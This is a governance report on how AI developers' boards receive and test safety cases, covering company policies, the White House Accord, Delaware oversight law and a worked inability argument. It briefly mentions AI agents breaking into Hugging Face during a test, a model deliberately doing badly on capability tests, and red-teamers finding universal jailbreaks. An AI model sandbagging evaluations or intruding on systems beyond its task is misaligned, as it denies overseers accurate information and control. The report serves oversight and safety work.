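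*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the trigger for approval more broadly. According to GovAI, the February 2026 version requires the board and the Trust to approve a decision that rests even partly on marginal risk. Under version 3.4, partial reliance on marginal risk only requires Anthropic to add the extra analysis. Anthropic's changelog records no amendment to the approval rule between the two versions, so GovAI was probably paraphrasing loosely, and a director should not count on its wider reading.

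The reporting schedule creates another gap, because Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Suppose a developer with the same rules publishes reports in February and August, and finishes a much more capable model in April. It must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks when it releases the model, but the steps above apply only to risk reports. Managers may send the analysis to the board early, but the policy doesn't require it, so directors could first read it on the same day as the public. For models deployed only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish such an analysis after determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. It must then explain in its next risk report how managers decided to deploy the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

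Anthropic's board used to have a more technical role. Before October 2024, it was supposed to approve the company's safety tests in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep up.

### What Anthropic's directors can still do

Corporate law gives the directors more power than the policy does. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and under Delaware law the board directs the company's business, so the directors could delay a release even after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved it. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the directors approve every change in consultation with the Trust.

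The board's right to choose the company's leaders backs up these powers, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes that choice as part of the board's basic job. But dismissing a chief executive is a drastic way to delay a model by six weeks, and it can fail. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

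Whether directors use their powers depends partly on who they are. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors and that the founders effectively control the other three seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock market listing, lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as a director and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, as chair of the board. As chair, she can influence how much time directors spend on a decision that her brother has already made.

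A committee may help with this. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both men come from outside Anthropic, but neither is known as an AI researcher, so they will probably need help with the technical parts of a risk report. The Standard does not describe the committee's powers, and it is unclear whether the committee could delay a release.

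The Trust's influence is less direct. It receives regular briefings and can ask for an outside review of a risk report, and its trustees advise the company's leaders on major AI risk decisions, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the filing gives the Trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to replace directors and hope the new ones would do it.

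In a serious dispute, the founders could also respond by dissolving the Trust. NPR reports that this requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of shareholder votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might use this route during an argument over whether to delay a model for more tests. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing the same way. The need for unanimity is an obstacle, but the trustees know that the founders have this option.

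In an earlier commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counted the board and the Trust among the "veto points" on big advances in capability, though he thought the policy rested mainly on trust because Anthropic could change it at any time. "Veto" overstates the board's power except where marginal risk plays a major role. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company gave up an earlier pledge to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic still promises to delay development in a few situations, for example if it has a clear lead over all competitors with a model that can automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy has no rule on whether the board or the managers decide that such a situation has arisen.

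### The rules at other developers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report for a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to deploy the model and whether to accept any residual risk. The board can reverse these decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees them and can demand information.

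OpenAI strengthened the committee in October 2025, when it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that it could restructure. The committee can now require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. It belongs to the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the business. It has members who can judge technical claims for themselves, including Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who became its chair in 2024, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and joined the committee in September 2026.

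Anthropic's directors are certain to receive the full risk report but rarely have to approve it. OpenAI's committee can stop any release, and the company has said that its leaders brief the committee on the safety tests of major models. But OpenAI has not published a rule on whether committee members see the full reports or a summary beforehand. Members who received only a reassuring summary the evening before a release would have little basis for using their power to stop it.

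Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is the closest of these policies to the safety-case approach. If a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, staff must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. In September 2025, Google extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework gives the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, no role in the decision.

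Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) leaves the decision to senior managers but does not name their posts. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI sets numerical limits on some test results and plans to make named employees responsible for particular risks, but does not state who approves a release.

| Developer and date of its rules | Decision | Who decides | Document | Role of the board |
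|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and what to develop or deploy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk report with internal comments | Informed afterwards; approves if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April and October 2025 | Release and acceptance of residual risk | Chief executive or a person he designates | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Committee oversees and can halt a release; the papers it receives are not public |
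| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | General release, and some internal use, of models past a threshold | An internal governance body | Safety case | Not public |
| Meta, February 2025 | Further development and release | Senior managers, posts not public | Risk assessment, format not public | Not public |
| xAI, August 2025 | Release | Not public | Test results compared with set limits | Not public |

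Developers revise these policies often, and a later version supersedes any entry here. A gap in the last column does not prove that a board is uninvolved. Alphabet's directors can ask for any paper, and may discuss major models regularly. But without a published rule, outsiders cannot tell whether they do, and a manager who chooses not to bring a safety case to the board breaks no commitment. The directors of Alphabet and Meta also oversee very large advertising businesses, and those of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, oversee rockets and satellites. A model can easily get less of their time than it would at a company that makes only AI models.

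### What governments ask of boards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out its four layers:

- controls inside the company that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
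- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The most useful part for directors may be how the reports reach them. Under Anthropic's policy, the risk report comes from management after the chief executive has approved it. An auditor who reports to a board committee gives directors a source that does not depend on managers' willingness to share bad news, but it does not give them a vote on releases. The committee checks whether controls work and whether the company repairs them, and a company could meet all four commitments while its chief executive alone decided on every release.

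The Accord is voluntary. As Mondaq notes, it creates no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of supervising it and contains no detailed standard for what an auditor must test. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the approach "self-policing". The government was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, published the day after the signing.

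The companies and the administration agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and its board committee will "aim to" have met to review compliance.

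Under this timetable, an auditor hired on the last permitted day has one month before the committee meets. The standards are due on the same day as the meeting deadline, so the auditor may have no final standards to audit against. The first reports to these committees will probably describe plans and appointments more than findings. Directors could use the first meeting to agree on what they want to receive later, including whether they see the auditor's report before or after management has edited it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee are obvious candidates for this role. Companies without such a committee have to create one or give the work to a committee that already has a full agenda.

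The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more detailed. It too is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories have to divide responsibility for severe risks among the people who oversee the risks, those who manage them day to day, those who support and monitor that work, and those who provide assurance that it is adequate. A company can meet the oversight requirement by assigning the role to a board committee, such as risk or audit, or to another suitable independent body. It can meet the monitoring requirement by appointing a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. Assurance providers report to the board or the independent body.

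Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, it also has to write a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. In it, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders contributed. The Code does not require the company to give this report to its directors, but they would do well to ask for it, because it contains much of what a board needs and they can compare it with the version that managers prepared for them.

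### The legal duty to be informed

The law, as well as voluntary rules, gives directors a reason to insist on papers. Courts have long held that directors must try to inform themselves. The leading case in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, is *In re Caremark* (1996).

Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The board had received compliance reports, the company had an internal audit plan and an ethics guide for staff, and its outside auditor had found no serious weakness in its controls. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, because he thought the claim against them was very weak. He held that directors must make a good-faith attempt to set up a system that brings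 them the information they need. If the system is reasonable and they still do not learn the details of wrongdoing, they are not at fault. Only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system, would make them liable.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and added that directors breach their duty if they have a system but consciously ignore the information it produces. For years, shareholders hardly ever won such a case.

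This changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a Texas company, makes only ice cream. Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated its products and three people died. Managers had received repeated reports of listeria and poor hygiene in the factories. According to the shareholder who sued, none of this reached the directors, who heard only favourable news about food safety. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell replied that it followed the food regulations, that inspectors visited, and that managers told the board about operations in general. The court rejected this argument and allowed the case to proceed. It reasoned that safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only food, and that the board itself must make an effort to monitor it.

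Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, a Delaware judge, applied the same reasoning to a much larger company in *In re Boeing* (2021), after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had an audit committee for risk in general, but according to the complaint no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and managers did not have to report on it regularly. The reports they sent were mostly about production and revenue. Employees' complaints about safety did not reach the directors. The board held its first call about the first crash more than three weeks afterward, and attendance was optional. Zurn let the plaintiffs proceed with claims that the directors had no system for monitoring safety and that they ignored the first crash as a warning. The directors' insurers later agreed to pay $237.5 million to settle.

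When the judges ruled, they had to assume that the allegations were true, and neither case went to trial, so no court established that they were. The rulings still show what kind of evidence matters, because the judges drew conclusions from what was missing from the minutes and board papers the shareholders had obtained. If no paper on safety reached the board and no minutes record a discussion of it, a judge can infer that the board did not try to oversee safety. Since Delaware amended its law in 2025, shareholders who ask to inspect a company's records mostly get formal documents of this kind, so the board pack has become even more important as evidence.

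A frontier AI developer would struggle to argue that safety is not critical to its business, since several of them warn publicly about catastrophes. But judges have mainly applied the *Caremark* test where a company broke the law, and have been reluctant to apply it to business risks that turned out badly. A director who heard about a lawful but reckless release might therefore escape liability. California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, reduces this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a separate framework for complying with this law, while the company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Directors who receive every risk report but never a paper on SB 53 compliance would miss the subject that a Delaware court is most likely to examine.

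Unlike the Delaware boards, which received too little information, the directors in Australia's Centro case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), received plenty. Centro, a group that owned shopping centres, published accounts in 2007 that classified about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term although it was due within a year. The accounts also omitted guarantees worth US$1.75 billion. The directors had approved the accounts after management and the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, raised no objection. Other board papers contained enough information for the directors to notice the mistakes, but the packs were long and complicated, and the directors relied on the experts.

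Justice John Middleton held that all of them had breached their duty of care. Directors may take advice, but they have to read the accounts themselves, understand them and compare them with what they know about the company. He rejected the volume of paper as an excuse, because a board can control how much it receives and can take more time to read it. The penalties were mild. The non-executive directors received none beyond the finding against them. The chief executive paid a fine of A$30,000, and the judge banned the finance chief from managing companies for two years.

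Middleton's reasoning depended on the Australian law that requires directors to approve the accounts. Usually, nobody requires an AI developer's directors to approve a risk report. A director of Anthropic who voted on one because of marginal risk would be closer to the position of the Centro directors, though with more legal protection. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on officers and experts, and lets companies exempt them from damages for mere carelessness. Even so, she would have approved a document of perhaps a hundred pages or more, and would find it hard to defend having read only the summary.

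## Building the safety case

A director can check a long document on risk more easily if the author has laid out the reasoning step by step. Buhl and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, divide a safety case into four parts, which an author can write in this order:

- scope: the system, and the conditions under which the case holds
- objectives: what "safe enough" means for this system
- arguments: why the system meets the objectives
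- evidence: the facts that support the arguments.

### Why the burden is on the developer

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once demonstrated safety mainly by following design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics doubted whether this made companies examine their own systems thoroughly. A company could follow every rule and still run a dangerous plant if the rule-makers had not foreseen its design. A safety case requires the company to analyse its own system, and readers assume the system is unsafe until the company convinces them otherwise.

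If models were presumed safe, a developer could release any model that nobody had shown to be dangerous. A developer that tested carelessly would find fewer dangers and get approval more easily. When the developer has to show that its model is safe, a missing test counts against release. The developer can also run that test most easily, because it has the model, the data and the staff. A mistaken release is also worse than an unnecessary delay, because it could kill people who had no say in the decision, while a delay loses the company revenue and makes its customers wait a few months for a better model.

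OpenAI accepted this burden for a training run in August 2026, without anyone having to show that the run itself would cause harm. In July, during a test, its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. There were also early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

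Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Buhl and colleagues accept that this could delay deployment. In their view, developers should not deploy a sufficiently advanced model until they can be reasonably confident that its risk is acceptable.

### The difference from a set of test results

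Suppose a system card reports that a model scored 35% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Nobody can base a decision on that number alone, so a safety case has to explain what it means, whether it would rise if a user connected the model to other software, and how it supports the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

The structure also helps after the case is finished. If the troubleshooting test later turns out to have been too easy, readers can trace which claims depended on it and check whether the conclusion still holds. Two directors who disagree about a release may find that they dispute only one claim, and can spend the meeting on it.

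To build a safety case, staff have to keep records of how they produced each result and write out reasoning they would otherwise leave implicit. Buhl and colleagues think templates could reduce this work, and that a developer that already manages its risks well would mostly face extra paperwork.

### Scope

In the scope, the author specifies the system, its safeguards and how people will access it, and states which later changes the case covers. The model in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone with a free account can send it requests, but it runs only on the developer's computers. A second AI system looks for violations of the usage policy and reports suspicious activity to staff.

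Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If they draw it too tightly, they miss risks the designer is responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to deal with risks the designer cannot control. For an AI model, the boundary should include the filters that block dangerous requests, since the safety case's author will want to count them as safeguards. It should also include any web browser or programming tool that the developer supplies with the model, because these tools let the model do more. It is harder to decide whether to include software that customers connect themselves, because the developer does not control it but can predict that customers will use it.

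Engineers also restrict the conditions of use. The maker of a self-driving car might claim only that it is safe on motorways in dry weather. Frontier models have no such limits, because millions of people use them for whatever they like, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every scenario. A developer can make its task easier by narrowing the scope, for instance by first writing a case that covers only a few hundred vetted companies, then a new one before general release. But declaring a use out of scope is not enough. If the case excludes medical diagnosis, the author may have to explain what will stop people from using the model for it.

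The scope of a safety case has to match the decision before the board. If the board votes on a release to the general public but the case covers only business customers, the directors have no safety case for what they are approving.

### Objectives

The objectives turn "safe enough" into something that readers can check. Authors can choose between several types, each with its own difficulty.

| Type of objective | Example | Difficulty |
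|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths | Nobody can measure such a small risk directly |
| Comparison | A self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver | There may be no suitable comparison, or the other system may be dangerous too |
| Capability threshold | The model scores below a set line on tests of dangerous skills | The author has to show that the line is in the right place |
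| General statement | The model poses no unacceptable risk | Readers can disagree about whether the model meets it |

Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use general statements or capability thresholds, and later ones to move towards direct measures of risk.

Some industries set two risk thresholds instead of one. A risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, and one below the lower threshold requires no further action. Between the two, the company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This approach can suit a board well, because in the middle range directors can ask any expert whether another safeguard is worth adding.

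A developer's safety framework may supply only part of a safety case's objective. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before release, so whoever writes a safety case would still have to decide what probability is low enough.

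Where no regulator sets the objectives, the developer chooses them. This choice is a judgement about how much danger a company may impose on the public, and directors can contribute to it without knowing machine learning. They should do so before the tests begin, because otherwise staff can pick a threshold after seeing that the model meets it.

### Arguments and evidence

The author next breaks the objective down into claims. A review should check both whether the objective follows if all the claims are true and whether the evidence supports each claim. People tend to concentrate on the evidence because questioning a test is easier than noticing that a claim is missing.

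To argue that a system meets an objective, the author can usually estimate the risk directly, compare the system with one that people already accept, or show that it follows recognised guidelines. For frontier AI, the most developed approach is the inability argument, in which the author estimates the risk as very low because the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if somebody wants it to.

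The evidence can include tests, forecasts, mathematical proofs, expert judgement, and records of plans and procedures. An author can test the value of each item by asking what it would look like if the claim were false. If a dangerous model would also pass a test, passing it is no evidence of safety. Reviewers should be able to reproduce at least some of the results, so the author has to describe the methods as well as the findings.

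### A worked argument

The inability argument below fills in a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who warn that a case like theirs might not be good enough even for near-term systems. The individual claims and test scores are illustrations. The decision is whether to release the new model from the earlier example, which the board will discuss in June.

The top claim is that the model, used as the scope describes, has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Five other claims support it.

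| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Staff have identified every plausible way in which the model could cause such an event | A report on possible risks, and an outside check of it |
| 2. A model below certain capability levels ("red lines") could not cause such an event in any of these ways | The views of named experts on where the red lines belong |
| 3. The model is currently below every red line | Test results, with the program that ran the tests |
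| 4. The tests bring out everything the model can do | A report by outside red-teamers, who tried to get dangerous help from the model by any means they could find |
| 5. The model will not cross a red line before the case expires | A forecast based on how much earlier models improved after release |

All five claims have to be true. If staff never considered attacks on water supplies, for example, claim 1 is false, and the other four cannot make up for it because nobody set a red line for that danger.

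Suppose one red line is a score of 60% on a test of whether the model can solve the problems beginners face when they try to grow a pathogen. The experts think a model below 60% would not help a beginner enough to matter. The new model scores 35%. Over a year, users' prompts and connected software are forecast to add up to 15 points, and further training up to 5, so the model could reach 55%, which is still below the line. A model that scored 45% would also be below the line at release, but its developer could not support claim 5, because the same improvements could take it to 65%.

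The argument depends on some assumptions:

- People can use the model only through the developer's own service. Nobody can download it and train it further.
- The developer's own further training uses no more than a tenth of the computing power that went into the original training.
- Better prompts and connected software do not improve the model faster than the forecast allows.

The allowances for a year of better prompting and a tenth more training come from the original sketch, and they determine when the case expires. If the board approves the release in June, the case expires the following June at the latest. It expires earlier if the developer exceeds the training limit, lets people download the model, or learns that somebody has got more than 55% out of it. The developer then has to write a new case before it can claim the model is safe enough.

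### What the numbers allow

Testing alone cannot assure directors that a model will never fail, because even a long run of trials without a failure is consistent with a small failure rate. Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of failing, and staff run *n* independent trials without a failure. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Staff can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 5%, so the largest failure rate they cannot rule out is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the true rate could still be 1%, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 5%.

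To show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, staff would therefore need about 30 million trials without a failure. The threshold is yearly, so each trial would have to represent a full year of public use, and sending the model 30 million prompts would not be enough. If staff sent 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refused them all, its failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If the public sent a million such requests a year, the model might answer 1,000 of them. The true failure rate could be even higher, because requests written by the same team tend to resemble one another and are not really independent.

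The inability argument avoids this problem because, if the model lacks a skill that an attacker needs, it does not matter how often attackers try. But the developer then depends on every claim in the argument being true.

Suppose staff are 95% confident in each of the five claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%. If they are not independent, it can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is lowest if no two claims can be false together, because their 5% chances of being false then add up to 25%. It is highest if the claims can only be false together, for instance because they all depend on the same assumption. To be at least 95% sure of the conclusion however the claims depend on each other, staff would need 99% confidence in each claim.

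A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so this does not mean a 23% chance of catastrophe. But doubt about the argument can still account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose the risk is close to zero if the argument is right and 1 in 10,000 per year if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 23% of 1 in 10,000, or about 1 in 44,000 per year, which is more than 200 times the threshold.

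An author who finds this can strengthen the weakest claim or choose an objective that the evidence can support, such as a capability threshold. If the author chooses a threshold, the board needs to know that it is a proxy for a risk nobody has measured. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to state how confident it is in each claim and in the conclusion, so that readers can do this arithmetic themselves.

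### Recording defeaters

Evidence rarely proves a claim for certain. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from one to the other. A good author looks for defeaters and writes them into the case, beside the claims they affect. For the worked argument, part of the record might look like this:

| Defeater | Where it applies | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals used another company's model in an attack of a type that the risk report does not mention | Claim 1 | Staff are studying the attack | Open |
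| The test had only 200 questions, so the model's true score could be as high as 42% | Evidence for claim 3 | Staff used 1,000 questions, and the highest plausible score fell to 38% | Resolved |
| The model may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly | Step from the test results to claim 4 | Staff trained a copy on similar questions to bring out hidden skills, and its score hardly rose | Reduced; some doubt remains |

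The defeater about the number of questions is more serious than it looks, because a true score of 42% plus the 20-point allowance for later improvements would give 62%, which is above the red line. The larger test brings this down to 58%. Staff could therefore answer the objection with a few days' work, but if nobody had raised it, readers could not have seen this gap in the case from the headline score of 35%.

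A resolved defeater should stay in the record, with the name of the person who raised it and the reason for closing it. If that reason later turns out to be wrong, staff can reopen the defeater without rediscovering the problem. An open defeater against a necessary claim means the developer has not yet made its case. If managers still want to go ahead, they are asking somebody to accept a residual risk, and they should make that request openly in the paper.

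An empty list is a bad sign, because it is more likely that nobody looked than that there was nothing to find. The author is also the wrong person to do all the looking, because they usually work for managers who, as earlier sections showed, often have reasons to leave doubts out of what they send to directors.

### When the model is capable of serious harm

Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved, and for some dangers this has now happened. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that models are beginning to cross their developers' own thresholds for high risk, and that outside testers have confirmed their strong abilities in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced preliminary evidence that Astra might meet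 the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed this in September.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. Models with Critical capability, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, also need safeguards during development. These rules may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

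When a model crosses a red line, claim 3 of the worked argument is false and the conclusion no longer follows. The argument can fail even before that. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or deliberately do badly on tests. Such a model might be harmless, but the developer has the burden of proof, so an inability argument fails if the developer can't rule out the danger.

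The developer may still be able to use an inability argument for other dangers. If a model is very good at cyberattacks but weak in biology, the developer can combine an inability argument about biological weapons with a different argument about cyberattacks.

That different argument can rest on safeguards against misuse. The author concedes that the model has the dangerous skill and argues that attackers cannot get enough use out of it. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse, filters that check requests and answers, identity checks for sensitive uses, and bans for people who break the rules. The claims could be these:

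1. Staff know what kinds of people might misuse the model, and how much skill, time and money they have.
2. The safeguards cover every way of getting dangerous help, including requests in other languages and requests split into harmless-looking pieces.
3. Getting past the safeguards takes more skill, time or money than these people have.
4. Any help that still gets through is too little to push the risk above the threshold.
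5. The developer will find and close new gaps before anyone can do serious harm with them.

For claim 3, the developer can pay red-teamers to attack the safeguards and measure how long they take to succeed. The most worrying result is a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on almost any dangerous question. FAR.AI's researchers estimated the cost of finding one for various models and types of danger. Where they found none, they calculated the lowest cost statistically consistent with their failure, an approach similar in spirit to the 3/*n* rule. Some safeguards held up well, but the researchers could break others quickly and cheaply. The results varied between types of danger as well as between companies, so a strong result for biology filters is not evidence about cybersecurity filters.

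A very low threshold is difficult to meet this way. Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model for a mass killing, and anyone who gets its help has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If the safeguards stop 99 of them, one person gets help, and the yearly chance of a mass killing is about 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the threshold in the worked argument. To meet the threshold, the safeguards could let through at most one attempt in a million, and by the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this would take about 3 million independent failed attacks. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because if one person publishes a universal jailbreak, all 100 can use it.

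Safety engineers have less experience with deliberate attacks. Long points out that they usually deal with harm from a system's intended use and leave attacks aside. Attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them, and they can also turn to another developer's model. One company's good safeguards may therefore reduce the total danger by less than its safety case suggests, even if the case is correct about the company's own model.

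A safeguards argument also needs stricter assumptions. Anyone who steals the model's parameters can run it without the filters, so the developer has to show that its computers are secure. For the same reason, this argument cannot support a release in which people download the model. It can also fail at any time, because one new jailbreak can make claim 3 false overnight. Under an inability argument, staff can watch a test score approach a red line over several months.

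### How far developers have adopted safety cases

Developers began with safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by March 2025. Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case for some models, while Anthropic relies on its risk reports (see the previous section). Meta and xAI did not commit to safety cases in the frameworks they published in 2025.

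OpenAI took up the idea after the Hugging Face break-in. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The technical guidelines cover training a model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it, so cases that follow them would rely largely on limiting what a model can do if it misbehaves.

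The procedure is more useful to other authors. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes it as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
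4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case. Auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause all the runs it affects.

The dissent is an organised search for defeaters by someone who did not write the case. The team must reply, so the company also has a written record of the disagreement that directors can read. The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to take the dissent seriously. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice.

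According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the rules cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or their release to customers. A board that wanted a safety case for a release in June could not rely on them to get one. Directors can read the case for a training run but have no veto. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have one as well. He considers the guidelines a large improvement, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

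By 18 November, OpenAI had moved from proposing safety cases to using them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board's committee may oversee them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. The announcement alone does not show how complete the cases are, or whether any would satisfy an engineer from the nuclear industry.

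Safety cases have no common standard yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed requiring every company to show that its safeguards are sufficient before its models pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how this would be enforced and what governments would do. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offers to help developers agree on good practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not want to impose requirements. For now, each developer decides what counts as a safety case and whether to write one.

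## Testing the case before the board relies on it

A board cannot assume a safety case is good, so someone other than its author has to test it first. Safety engineers disagree about how much to trust even a well-tested case, and much of their debate concerns a British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006.

### Looking for support and overlooking danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what we already believe and explain away the rest. An author who has to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and may never look hard for ways it could kill someone. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also complains that most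 writing on safety cases explains how to prepare them, and hardly anyone has studied whether they work.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why it matters what people were looking for. Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Its developer can run so many tests that an author looking for reassuring results would find some for 99% of safe models and for 90% of dangerous ones. When the author presents such results, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to

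(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 18.5%.

Now suppose that a second team spends a month trying to cause harm with the model. It would succeed with 80% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm about 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 5.3%.

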